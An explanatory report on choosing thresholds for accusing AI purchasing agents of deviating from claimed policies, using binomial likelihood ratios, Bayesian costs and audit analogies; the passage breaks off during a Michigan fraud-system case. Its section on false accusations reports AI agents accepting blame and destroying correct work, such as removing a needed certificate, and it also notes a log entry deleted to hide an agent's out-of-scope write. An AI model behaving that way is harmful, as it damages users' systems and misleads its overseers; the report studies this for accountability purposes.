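# Setting accusation thresholds for AI agents from the costs of false accusations and missed deviations

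## What an accusation against an AI agent has to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, and carries them out through software tools. The person or firm that runs the agent, its operator, often makes claims to customers, trading partners or regulators about how it behaves. Some claims rule out an action entirely, such as paying an unapproved merchant. Others state how often the agent does something. For example, an operator might say that when several suppliers offer comparable terms, its purchasing agent picks one affiliated with the operator 10% of the time. An agent's claimed policy is the set of probabilities with which its operator says it chooses among actions, and an agent that follows a different policy is deviating.

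Suppose the agent picks the affiliated supplier in 16 of 100 orders. That could be favouritism or luck, so anyone who wants to accuse the operator has to decide how much evidence is enough. The accusation threshold is the least evidence at which the accuser goes ahead. A low threshold leads to accusations against honest operators whose agents picked that supplier often by chance, but a high one lets most operators who misdescribe their agents avoid accusation.

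### Why an honest agent can look guilty

The randomness starts with the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a language model produces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the path from a token to an action. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then typically draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator, and the model predicts the next token from the text that now includes it. When the output is complete, the surrounding software parses it into an action, executes the action and feeds the result back to the model. One different draw early on can therefore lead the agent to make a different purchase.

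Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' behaviour varies when their environment stays the same. He ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The agents called much the same tools in the same order (mean similarity 0.87, where 1 means identical), but agreed less on the arguments they passed to those tools (0.69). The choice of supplier would normally be such an argument. This is limited evidence, since much of the variation was in search phrases and date formats, and the models are now old. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) has a similar result over 8,000 runs. On identical inputs, the most consistent of four models averaged 2.3 distinct action sequences and the least consistent 4.2. Neither experiment examined supplier choice or tested whether an agent's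 frequencies stay stable from month to month, so a claimed policy of exactly 10% is an idealisation.

### What a complete log leaves open

The natural response is to keep better records. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows what good records can achieve for ordinary software. Each computer in a network logs its messages and signs a running fingerprint of the log, so any later change to the log conflicts with signatures that other computers already hold. An auditing computer then runs the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software and compares the outputs with the logged ones. A mismatch proves a fault, and a computer that follows the rules is never exposed as faulty.

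All of this requires the software to be deterministic. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *CSAR* that if a program chooses at random, an honest choice that differs from the reference copy's would count as a fault. Publishing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, would make the replay match, but it would also let everyone predict the program's future choices. They proposed a generator that supplies a proof for each random number after its use and keeps later numbers unpredictable.

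An operator could in principle draw a certified random number for each order and have the purchasing agent pick the affiliated supplier only when the number is below 0.1. An auditor could then check each order separately, without a threshold. But when an agent is built on a language model, its choice of supplier normally comes out of the token sampling. According to Hydari and Iqbal, replaying that exactly requires the same model weights, context, decoding procedure, random state and numerical environment. Outsiders seldom have all of these. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking that a provider ran the model it claims, has to use a statistical test even when the seed is known, because harmless numerical noise also produces mismatches. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an audit system for groups of agents and machines, gets exact replays only where the operator has fixed the model, the seeds and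 the serving setup. On hosted models it uses repeated replays and a confidence interval instead.

A complete and untampered log of orders shows that the agent chose the affiliated supplier 16 times, but not which policy it was following, because a 10% policy and a 20% policy can both produce that log. A fuller log might help. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include the agent's instructions and written reasoning among the things worth logging, and observe that intent often appears in the reasoning before any action reflects it. An instruction to favour the affiliate would be strong evidence against the agent, but a trading partner who sees only orders has no such evidence.

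### Provable violations and statistical deviations

Some violations need no threshold. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for these. A provider registers promises about its agent and puts money in escrow on a blockchain. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond, and an independent verifier runs a fixed test on the recorded tool calls. If the test finds a violation, the user receives the payout and the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

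The scheme covers only what Hua and colleagues call objective violations, which break a rule that can be stated formally, such as never sending money to a particular account number. Subjective rules, such as their example of a ban on sending money to people the user doesn't like, need interpretation.

Tampering counts too. If the provider's record goes missing or fails to match the fingerprints committed earlier, the provider loses the claim. In one trial the agent wrote a file outside its permitted scope and the provider deleted the entry before committing the log. The claim failed when the user held no signed checkpoint and succeeded when the user had one. (A payout for a missing record doesn't show that the agent misbehaved, as Hua and colleagues note. It shows that the provider didn't keep or hand over the evidence.)

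Even here, "provable" means provable from the record under the rule as written. The scheme caught 63.6% of 709 runs that contained a violation and raised a false alarm on 6.7% of 298 clean runs. When the software around the agent logged permissions in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. Detection varied widely by benchmark. With the original logs, it was 93% on a benchmark of planted attacks and 18% on customer-service tasks, where language models had supplied the labels. Most false alarms arose because the user had authorised something only in ordinary prose. For example, one user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address. The test flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list.

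The claim that an agent picks the affiliated supplier in 10% of orders fits neither of the two categories. It is precise, so it isn't subjective in Hua and colleagues' sense, but strictly speaking no number of orders can disprove it. Their scheme's objective promises include caps on how often an agent takes an action, so an operator could promise at most 17 affiliated orders in any 100. That cap is already an accusation threshold, and someone has to choose the number. A verifier can check it mechanically, but it is a different promise from the 10% policy, and an agent that follows the policy faithfully will break it about once in every hundred reviews.

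### One hundred orders

Suppose the purchasing agent picks the affiliated supplier in 10% of comparable orders under its claimed policy and in 20% under a deviating one. A reviewer examines 100 independent orders and knows both percentages, but not which policy the agent runs. These assumptions favor the reviewer, who in practice may have to guess the size of the deviation and may find that orders from the same week resemble each other.

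If the agent picks the affiliated supplier with probability p, the probability of exactly x such orders is C(100, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(100 − x), where C(100, x) is the number of ways to place x affiliated orders among the 100. The honest agent averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. The deviating agent averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The two distributions overlap where it matters:

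| Affiliated orders in 100 | Honest agent (10%) | Deviating agent (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 45.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 to 14 | 47.6% | 7.8% |
| 15 to 19 | 7.1% | 38.0% |
| 20 to 24 | 0.2% | 40.8% |
| 25 or more | 0.001% | 13.1% |

Counts from 15 to 19 are hard to judge because deviating agents produce them 38% of the time and honest agents about 7% of the time.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a given count points to deviation: it is how many times more probable the record is under the deviating policy than under the claimed one. Dividing one binomial probability by the other cancels C(100, x), which leaves

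(0.2 / 0.1)^x × (0.8 / 0.9)^(100 − x) = 2^x × (8/9)^(100 − x).

Each affiliated order multiplies the ratio by 2, and every other order multiplies it by 8/9. Replacing an ordinary order with an affiliated one therefore multiplies the ratio by 2 ÷ (8/9), or 2.25. With 14 affiliated orders the ratio is 0.65, so the record still slightly favours the honest policy. With 15 it is 1.47, and each further replacement multiplies it by 2.25 again.

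Now suppose the reviewer accuses every agent whose count reaches some threshold. The false accusation rate is the share of honest agents accused in one review. The detection rate is the share of deviating agents accused, and the remainder are missed deviations. The exact binomial figures, rounded, are these:

| Accuse at this count or above | False accusation rate | Detection rate | Missed deviations | Likelihood ratio at exactly this count |
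|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.26% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 1.47 |
| 16 | 3.99% | 87.1% | 12.9% | 3.31 |
| 17 | 2.06% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 7.44 |
| 18 | 1.00% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 16.8 |
| 19 | 0.46% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 37.7 |
| 20 | 0.20% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 84.8 |
| 21 | 0.08% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 191 |
| 22 | 0.03% | 34.6% | 65.4% | 429 |

No threshold in the table keeps both false accusations and missed deviations low. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cuts false accusations from about 73 per 1,000 honest agents to 2, but it also misses nearly half of the deviating agents. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

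To turn these figures into the probability that an accused agent is deviating, the reviewer also needs a prior, the probability of deviation before anyone looks at the record. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which can be converted to the posterior, the probability of deviation given the record. For an agent with exactly 18 affiliated orders, the likelihood ratio is 16.8. If one agent in ten deviates, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 16.8 / 9, or about 1.9 to 1, and the posterior is 65%. If one agent in a hundred deviates, the same record gives a posterior of 14%.

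The same thing happens across a population. If 10 of 1,000 agents are deviating and the threshold is 18, the review will accuse about 7 deviating agents and about 10 honest ones. Most of the accusations will be false, even though only about 1% of the honest agents are accused.

If the operator had claimed that its agent never picks the affiliated supplier, a single such order would have probability zero under the claimed policy. The likelihood ratio would then be infinite, and the prior wouldn't matter unless it was also zero. Under the 10% policy, the ratio is always finite. An agent following that policy would pick the affiliated supplier in all 100 orders with probability 10^-100. Anyone would accuse an agent that did this, but they would still be relying on a threshold.

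### Who accuses, and what an accusation sets off

The accuser may be a counterparty, such as a supplier that lost orders or a customer who paid too much. It may also be an auditor, a platform that hosts many operators' agents, or a regulator. These accusers have different interests. Du and Chen observe that after an accident involving a fleet of machines, the vendor, algorithm provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all have reason to blame someone else. A user in Hua and colleagues' scheme collects money if the claim succeeds, and the bond is meant to discourage unfounded claims.

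The consequences of an accusation can be mild or severe. *PeerReview* distinguishes a computer under suspicion from one that an auditor has exposed. Well-behaved computers stop dealing with a suspected computer until it answers the outstanding challenge, then trust it again, but exposure is permanent. Haeberlen and colleagues expected the threat of exclusion and public embarrassment to deter some faults. In the insurance scheme, the escrow pays out automatically once the verifier finds a violation. Many sanctions lie between a request for an explanation and exclusion from a market, and evidence that justifies the request may fall well short of justifying exclusion.

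Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof when reading agents' logs depends on the purpose. Someone searching for agents that delete databases should flag every possible case, because such events are rare and a person can check each one and discard the false ones. That advice doesn't apply to the purchasing agent. Anyone can see that a database was deleted, but the claimed policy allows each of 18 affiliated orders, so rereading them won't show whether the agent is biased or the pattern arose by chance. To learn more, the accuser needs new orders or access to the operator's records.

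## Computing a threshold from two costs and a prior

A reviewer who can't get new orders or the operator's records has to decide from the 100 orders at hand. Under Bayesian decision theory, the branch of statistics that deals with choices under uncertainty, the reviewer puts a cost on each kind of mistake and accuses whenever accusing has the lower expected cost.

### Deriving the rule

Let C_F be the cost of a false accusation, C_M the cost of a missed deviation, and q the posterior probability of deviation. If the reviewer accuses, the accusation is false with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_F. If the reviewer doesn't accuse, the expected cost is q × C_M. Accusing is cheaper when

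(1 − q) × C_F < q × C_M.

Adding q × C_F to both sides gives C_F < q × (C_F + C_M), so the reviewer should accuse when

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes cost the same, and 80% if a false accusation costs four times as much as a missed deviation.

To get from a posterior to a number of orders, it helps to write the same condition as odds: q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Writing π for the prior, the condition becomes

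likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

The reviewer can apply this test to each possible count separately, because the expected cost of the whole review is a sum over the counts, and choosing the option with the lower expected cost at each count minimises that sum. For the purchasing agent, the likelihood ratio rises with every extra affiliated order, so all counts above some number pass the test and all counts below it fail. A single threshold therefore does as well as any more complicated rule.

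Each cost is how much worse the mistake is than the correct decision about the same agent. Suppose a deviating agent will do 120 units of further harm unless someone accuses its operator, and pursuing the accusation costs 20 units. Missing the deviation is then 100 units worse than catching it, so C_M is 100.

Vars (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, applied an equivalent formula to lawsuits claiming that the person who made a will lacked mental capacity. He measured each outcome by how likely the estate was to go where that person wanted. He assumed that a valid will always achieves this and, for his low-end estimate, that an invalid one never does. If the court throws out the will, the law's default rules divide the estate, and in four studies those rules matched people's wishes at most 31% of the time. The cost of throwing out a valid will is therefore 1 − 0.31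 = 0.69, and the cost of upholding an invalid one is 0.31. With these costs, the court should require a probability of at least 0.69 that the person lacked capacity before throwing out the will, compared with 0.5 if the two errors were equally costly.

The derivation treats C_F as the same at every count. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected to this kind of assumption, arguing that convicting an innocent person on barely sufficient evidence might be worse than convicting one on evidence that looked overwhelming. Vars replied that the strength of the case makes no difference to the person wrongly convicted. Even if Tribe is right, the rule still works, because the reviewer could use a different C_F at each count.

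### The purchasing agent at a 5% prior

Suppose a false accusation costs 200, a missed deviation costs 100, and 5% of agents deviate. (These figures are invented. A real C_F would include the honest operator's lost business, and a real C_M would include lost deterrence.)

The posterior has to exceed 200/300, or 2/3. The prior odds against deviation are 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 2 × 19 = 38. A count of 19 affiliated orders gives a ratio of 37.7, just short, and a count of 20 gives 84.8. The reviewer should therefore accuse at 20 or more, which means accusing 0.198% of honest agents and catching 53.98% of deviating ones.

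Among 1,000 agents, of which 50 deviate, the reviewer would accuse 27 of the deviating agents and about 2 of the 950 honest ones, so about 6.5% of the accusations would be false. A cutoff of 2/3 allows up to a one-in-three chance that any single accusation is false, but the overall rate is far lower because most accused agents have posteriors well above the cutoff. Even an agent with exactly 20 affiliated orders has a posterior of 82%.

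The expected cost per review at any threshold is 0.95 × 200 × (false accusation rate) + 0.05 × 100 × (share of deviations missed). Rounded to two decimals:

| Accuse at this count or above | Cost from false accusations | Cost from missed deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.58 | 0.64 | 8.22 |
| 17 | 3.91 | 0.96 | 4.88 |
| 18 | 1.90 | 1.36 | 3.26 |
| 19 | 0.87 | 1.81 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
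| 21 | 0.15 | 2.80 | 2.95 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| 23 | 0.02 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| Never accuse | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Thresholds of 19 and 20 have almost the same total cost, and setting the threshold too low raises that cost more than setting it too high. Each step down roughly doubles the share of honest agents accused, and there are 19 honest agents for every deviating one. A threshold of 17 is barely better than never accusing anyone, and 16 is worse. Above the optimum, the total cost can't exceed 5.00. A reviewer unsure between two thresholds near the optimum should therefore choose the higher one.

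That advice depends on deviation being rare. If half of all agents deviated, the best threshold would be 16, and setting it two orders of magnitude too low would cost about as much (14.7) as setting it two orders of magnitude too high (14.6).

### How precise the costs need to be

Nobody will know C_F and C_M exactly, so it matters how far the threshold moves when they change. With the prior still at 5%:

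| C_F / C_M | Posterior must exceed | Likelihood ratio must exceed | Accuse at | False accusation rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 | 19 | 0.46% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 67% | 38 | 20 | 0.20% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 95 | 21 | 0.08% | 44.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 380 | 22 | 0.03% | 34.6% |

A twentyfold change in the cost ratio moves the threshold by only three orders. Each additional order multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.25, so the threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. The reviewer should accuse when the count exceeds (ln R + 11.78) / 0.811, where R is the required likelihood ratio. Doubling the cost ratio raises the threshold by about 0.85 of an order.

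Moving the threshold by three orders cuts the detection rate from 64% to 35% but changes the expected cost much less. If the true ratio is 2 and the reviewer guesses 5, the expected cost is 10% above the minimum, and a guess of 20 puts it 24% above. Guessing too low is much worse. If the true ratio is 20 (C_F = 2,000, with C_M still 100) and the reviewer guesses 1, the expected cost is 10.5, compared with a minimum of 3.9. Never accusing anyone would have an expected cost of 5.0. With 100 orders and rare deviation, rough estimates are good enough as long as they don't badly understate the harm of a false accusation.

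The prior affects the threshold in the same way, because it multiplies the cost ratio in the formula. With the ratio kept at 2, a prior of 10% gives a threshold of 19 and a prior of 1% gives 22. Kaye (1987) explained in *Apples and Oranges*, an article on statistics and the burden of persuasion, that the posterior is personal, since people with different background knowledge can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but the cutoff depends only on the relative losses from the two errors. A supplier who thinks half of all agents deviate and a platform that thinks 1% do can therefore agree on a cutoff of 2/3, but the supplier will want to accuse at a count of 16 and the platform at 22.

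Vars notes that the choice between two fixed standards depends on how many cases are strong or weak, although the best cutoff does not. Suppose a platform's rules allow only a threshold of 18 or 22. At a 5% prior, their costs are almost the same, 3.26 and 3.33. At a 1% prior, the cost is 2.25 for 18 and 0.72 for 22.

Costs matter much more when the reviewer has seen few actions. The threshold for n orders is (ln R + 0.1178 × n) / 0.811, where ln R depends on the costs and stays fixed as n grows. With 1,000 orders, cost ratios of 1, 5 and 20 give thresholds of 149, 151 and 153. With any of these, the reviewer would catch more than 99.9% of deviating agents and accuse fewer than one honest agent in 100,000, so there is little reason to argue about which cost ratio to use.

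With 20 orders, the same ratios give thresholds of 7, 9 and 11, and the detection rates are 8.7%, 1.0% and 0.06%, respectively. With so few orders, whether the review catches any deviating agents depends largely on the cost estimate.

Weak evidence per order has a similar effect. If the deviating agent picks the affiliated supplier in 12% of orders instead of 20%, the thresholds are 26, 34 and 40 even with 100 orders. At the lowest of these, the reviewer would catch about one deviating agent in 10,000. The reviewer needs more orders, since better cost estimates won't help much here.

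### An audit of employers who decide partly at random

Regulators face a similar problem in detecting discrimination by employers. An employer that ignores a black applicant might also have ignored a white applicant with the same résumé, so a single decision is weak evidence of discrimination. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) works out how a regulator could decide which employers to investigate, using experiments in which researchers sent made-up applications to real vacancies and randomly assigned them distinctively white or black names.

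Kline and Walters assumed that each employer has its own fixed probability of calling back white applicants and its own fixed probability of calling back black applicants, and that callbacks are independent across applications. An employer discriminates if the two probabilities differ. Equal probabilities correspond to the claimed policy, although the law doesn't specify what the common probability should be.

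Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an early version of the same work, gave the regulator a linear loss, with one fixed cost for each innocent employer investigated and another for each discriminating employer not investigated. They proved that the regulator should investigate when the posterior probability of discrimination exceeds the first cost divided by the sum of the two, which is the rule derived above. They set the costs at 4 and 1, which gives a cutoff of 80%.

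In *Reasonable Doubt*, the working paper that preceded the published article, Kline and Walters (2020) fitted a model with two types of employer, one of which treats black and white applicants alike. Their main data came from an experiment that sent four applications to each of 2,305 vacancies. They estimated that 17% of employers discriminate against black applicants, and that at these employers the odds of a callback are more than 50 times higher for a white applicant than for a black one.

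With two white and two black applications per vacancy, hardly any employer reaches the 80% cutoff, so the regulator catches almost no one. With five of each, the regulator would detect about 7.5% of the discriminating employers and investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Sending five strong black applications and five weak white ones would raise detection to roughly 10%. These figures are calculated from the fitted model, and no regulator carried out the investigations. More than 90% of discriminating employers would still escape detection, even though they discriminate heavily in the model, because ten applications reveal so little about each employer.

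Kline and Walters compared this with a conventional significance test at the 1% level, which accuses an employer only if an innocent one would produce such lopsided callbacks less than 1% of the time. In the four-application design, that test is equivalent to a posterior cutoff of only 33%, and most of its accusations would be wrong.

The cause is the same as with the 1,000 purchasing agents. Kaye warned lawyers against reading a significance level as a posterior probability. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Supplement to "Reasonable Doubt"*, proved the general result that if the regulator investigates only employers whose posterior probability of discriminating is above a cutoff, the expected share of investigations that target innocent employers is at most one minus the cutoff. A fixed significance level does not limit this share, which approaches 100% as discrimination becomes rarer.

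For the purchasing agent, a threshold of 18 gives a 1% false-positive rate. With that threshold, 21% of accusations are false at a 5% prior, and more than half are false at a 1% prior. The Bayes rule sets the threshold at 22 for the 1% prior, which reduces the share of false accusations to about 8%.

### Choosing without a trusted prior

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the prior, which a reviewer with records from many operators can estimate. Kline and Walters illustrate the method with an older experiment that sent two white and two black applications to each vacancy. If an employer ignores race and calls back two of the four applicants, the chance that both are white is one in six. Among the employers that called back two applicants, 34% called back only the two white ones. From the full pattern of callbacks, Kline and Walters calculated that at most 56% of the employers that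 called back two applicants don't discriminate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an employer who called back only the two white applicants doesn't discriminate is therefore at most (1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34, or 27%.

A reviewer of purchasing agents can use similar reasoning to find a lower bound on the deviation rate without knowing how far the deviating agents depart from 10%. If every agent were honest, 0.2% would reach 20 affiliated orders. Suppose that 2.9% do, as would happen if 5% of agents were deviating. Even if every deviating agent reached 20, at least (0.029 − 0.002) / (1 − 0.002), or 2.7%, of agents would have to be deviating to explain the excess. Using this lower bound as the prior raises the required likelihood ratio from 38 to 72, but the threshold stays at 20.

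However, the estimate is only as accurate as the 0.2%, which assumes that orders are independent. If orders from the same week resemble each other, honest agents will reach 20 more often than that, and the reviewer will mistake the extra spread for deviation. Kline and Walters checked for such dependence in data from an experiment in Mexico City that sent eight applications to each job. If callbacks are independent, every sequence with the same total number of callbacks should be equally common. They found no sign of dependence (p = 0.53), but they suspected that the assumption would hold less well if employers received many more applications. A reviewer could run the same check on a log of orders by testing whether affiliated orders bunch together.

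Different ways of estimating the population can also give different posteriors for the same record. When an employer in the main experiment called back both white applicants and neither black applicant, the method that bounds the share of discriminators gave a posterior of at least 85%, while the two-type model gave 62%. With an 80% cutoff, a regulator would investigate this employer if they used the bound but not if they used the model.

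Alternatively, the reviewer can guard against the worst case with a minimax rule, which picks the threshold with the lowest maximum expected cost across all the populations the reviewer considers possible. Suppose the reviewer of purchasing agents knows nothing about the prior. For any threshold, the worst case is then either that all agents are honest or that all of them deviate. With C_F = 200 and C_M = 100, the worst-case expected cost is 14.5 at a threshold of 15, 12.9 at 16 and 19.2 at 17, so the minimax threshold is 16.

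That is also the threshold for someone who believes half of all agents deviate. If only 5% do, using it costs 8.22 per review, more than never accusing anyone. Minimax is more useful when the reviewer can narrow the range of possible priors. If the prior must lie between 1% and 10%, the minimax threshold is 19, close to the 20 that a 5% prior gives.

In both cases the cautious reviewer accuses more agents than one who trusts a 5% prior. Kline and Walters originally found the same effect, but much larger. Their worst-case regulator considered every population consistent with the callback data and set a cutoff of 18%, while a regulator who trusted the two-type model would use 80%. The linear loss penalizes passing over an employer that discriminates slightly as much as passing over one that discriminates heavily. The callback data can't rule out a population in which a great many employers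 discriminate slightly, so the worst-case regulator worried most about missing them.

By 2020 the result had reversed. Kline and Walters now used a loss in which the benefit of an investigation grows with the severity of the discrimination, while its cost stays fixed. The worst-case cutoff became 83%, slightly above the model's 80%, and the published article also reports slightly fewer investigations under the worst-case rule. Under this loss, investigating employers who discriminate only trivially wastes money, so a regulator guarding against the possibility that most employers are like this investigates less. The two cutoffs are close because the callback data leave little uncertainty about expected losses at cutoffs this high. The gap is larger at lower cutoffs, such as 40%.

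The same choice arises for an agent that picks the affiliated supplier in 11% of orders. If missing this agent costs as much as missing one that picks the supplier in 20% of orders, a reviewer guarding against the worst case should plan for a market full of 11% agents and accuse more often. If the cost is proportional to the excess over 10%, missing the 11% agent costs only a tenth as much, and accusing its operator may not be worthwhile.

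## Estimating what a false accusation costs an honest operator

So far this report has used an invented figure of 200 units for the cost of a false accusation. To replace it with an estimate, the reviewer should compare what happens to an honest operator after an accusation with what would have happened without one, and add up the differences.

The penalty is the easiest item to estimate because the contract or the platform's rules state it. For lost contracts and access, the right figure is lost profit, which is the lost revenue minus the running costs the operator saves while its agent is idle. Answering the charge takes staff time, lawyers and often an expert who can retrieve logs and rerun the agent. Reputational damage is harder to estimate because it can continue after the operator is cleared. The reviewer could compare the operator's later orders with those of similar operators that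 nobody accused, leaving out any lost contracts already counted.

Finally, an accused operator may withdraw honest business. It might remove the affiliated supplier from the agent's list altogether, even though that supplier is sometimes the best choice. (Operators that nobody has accused may do the same out of fear, and a socially optimal threshold has to allow for this wider chilling.)

Suppose a platform takes a penalty from an honest operator and suspends it for a month, with no appeal. These invented figures add up to the earlier 200:

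| Item | Cost to the operator | Effect on everyone else | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 80 | gain of 80 | 0 |
| Contracts and access lost during the suspension | 50 | gain of 30 | 20 |
| Answering the charge | 30 | none | 30 |
| Trade lost afterwards through damaged reputation | 25 | gain of 15 | 10 |
| Honest business withdrawn | 15 | loss of 15 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | gain of 110 | 90 |

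The penalty is a transfer, meaning someone else gains what the operator loses. Much of the lost trade is also a transfer, because rivals take over some of the orders. Legal fees reflect a real loss, because the lawyers could have spent their time on other work. Society loses more from withdrawn business than the operator does, because customers lose too.

A reviewer who counts the operator's whole loss accuses at 20 affiliated orders, as before. With C_M still at 100 and a 5% prior, a reviewer who counts only the loss to society needs a likelihood ratio above 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 to accuse. A count of 18 gives a ratio of 16.8, so the threshold is 19. With only 20 orders to review, counting only that loss lowers the threshold from 8 to 7 and raises the detection rate from 3.2% to 8.7%.

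The reviewer has to remove transfers from C_M too, because removing them from C_F alone would bias the reviewer towards accusing. When a deviating agent overpays the affiliate, part of the customer's loss is the affiliate's gain. If 55 of the 100 units in C_M are transfers, removing transfers from both costs leaves C_F at 90 and C_M at 45, so the ratio is 2 again and the threshold returns to 20.

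Counting transfers in full is also defensible. An honest operator does not deserve to lose 80 units, whoever receives them. Operators also consider all their own losses, including transfers, when they decide whether to stay in the market.

### When honest operators leave

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, give a condition for honest operators to stay. Their protocol is for markets in which providers run neural networks on their own hardware. A provider posts its result along with a deposit, and anyone who reruns the computation can challenge it. Different chips round numbers differently, so the protocol accepts results within a tolerance. A provider whose result falls outside it forfeits a penalty from the deposit. Honest providers will take part only if

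reward per task ≥ running cost + (false accusation rate × penalty).

The rate here has to be the chance of a false accusation per task. If the protocol checks only one task in twenty, this is the error rate of a single check divided by twenty.

For the purchasing agent, the penalty should be replaced with everything a false accusation costs the operator. Suppose a unit is worth $100, so that the total is $20,000, and that the operator earns $1,000 in fees on each batch of 100 orders. If the platform reviews every batch, the expected cost of false accusations is:

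| Accuse at this count or above | False accusation rate | Expected cost per batch | Profit margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.00% | $200 | 20% |
| 19 | 0.46% | $92 | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.20% | $40 | 4.0% |
| 21 | 0.08% | $16 | 1.6% |
| 22 | 0.03% | $6 | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 20, the review clears 998 of every 1,000 honest agents, but an honest operator with a 3% margin will still leave, because it makes $30 per batch and loses $40 to expected false accusations. The original condition counts only the $8,000 penalty, which puts the break-even margin at 1.6% and wrongly implies that this operator stays.

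Averages also understate the danger to small firms, which may close over a $20,000 cost that a large firm can absorb. An operator that fills one batch a week has a 9.8% chance of at least one false accusation in a year.

Lowering the penalty would help honest operators, but it would also make cheating cheaper. Yao and colleagues calculate that, to deter a provider from secretly running a cheaper model, the penalty must exceed

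(money saved by cheating) / (detection rate − false accusation rate).

Together, the two conditions imply that an honest provider's expected loss rises steeply with the false accusation rate. Suppose cheating saves 40 cents on a task that pays $1, and the protocol catches 5% of cheats. If the false accusation rate is 0.1%, the penalty must exceed $8.16, and at that penalty an honest provider expects to lose 0.8 cents per task. At 1%, the penalty must exceed $10, and the expected loss is 10 cents. At 4%, the penalty must exceed $40, and the expected loss is $1.60, which is more than the task pays.

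Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because their test is very accurate. Across four models and four types of graphics processor, the version of the test with measured tolerances never led to a dispute against an honest provider. Rounding errors vary much less than an agent's choice of supplier, so a reviewer of purchasing agents can't expect the same accuracy from 100 orders.

### Accusing the agent instead of its operator

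An accuser who can write to the agent directly can cause damage that doesn't appear in the table of costs. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do when someone falsely blames them for a problem. They built 365 tasks and ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model edit files and run commands. In every scored run, the work was correct before the accusation arrived. The agent could find records supporting the work, but the facts that would have settled the matter were on systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

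In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed an approved security certificate for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, but removed it anyway. Mao and colleagues measured such damage by replaying later events, here 60 connection attempts, and counting the failures. Another language model judged whether the agent had at least partly accepted blame, and it agreed with human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked.

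| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work | Highest possible likelihood ratio of a confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 2.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 1.5 |

Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates of all 14 models. Qwen 3.5 9B accepted blame most often, and MiniMax M2.7 did damage most often. Some models, including Opus 5, did damage more than twice as often as they accepted blame, so a model that denies the charge may still damage the work.

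The last column is calculated from the second. If an innocent agent confesses 41% of the time, a guilty agent can be at most 1/0.41, or 2.4, times as likely to confess, which happens if it always confesses. For most of these models, an accuser who asks the agent whether it favours the affiliate will learn little from a yes.

A person at the operator's firm can check an accusation before deciding what to do. An agent takes the accusation as an input when choosing its next action, and the most natural next action is often a correction. An honest purchasing agent that is told it favours the affiliate might cancel sound orders or stop buying from the affiliate. Its customers would then get worse deals, its later orders would no longer follow the claimed policy, and a reviewer who examined those orders would be measuring the effect of the accusation. A 20% chance that the agent does 50 units of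 damage adds 10 to C_F.

That 20% may be too high for a purchasing agent, because Mao and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt agents into harmful corrections. In their tests on two models, requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8%. They didn't test true accusations, so these safeguards might also stop agents from fixing real mistakes. The simplest precaution is to send the accusation to the operator and keep it out of anything the agent reads.

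### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's account and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The system had no means of judging intent, but anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, was found guilty of intentional fraud by default. Claimants who replied could still be found guilty for ticking certain boxes, even if they said the mistake was unintentional.

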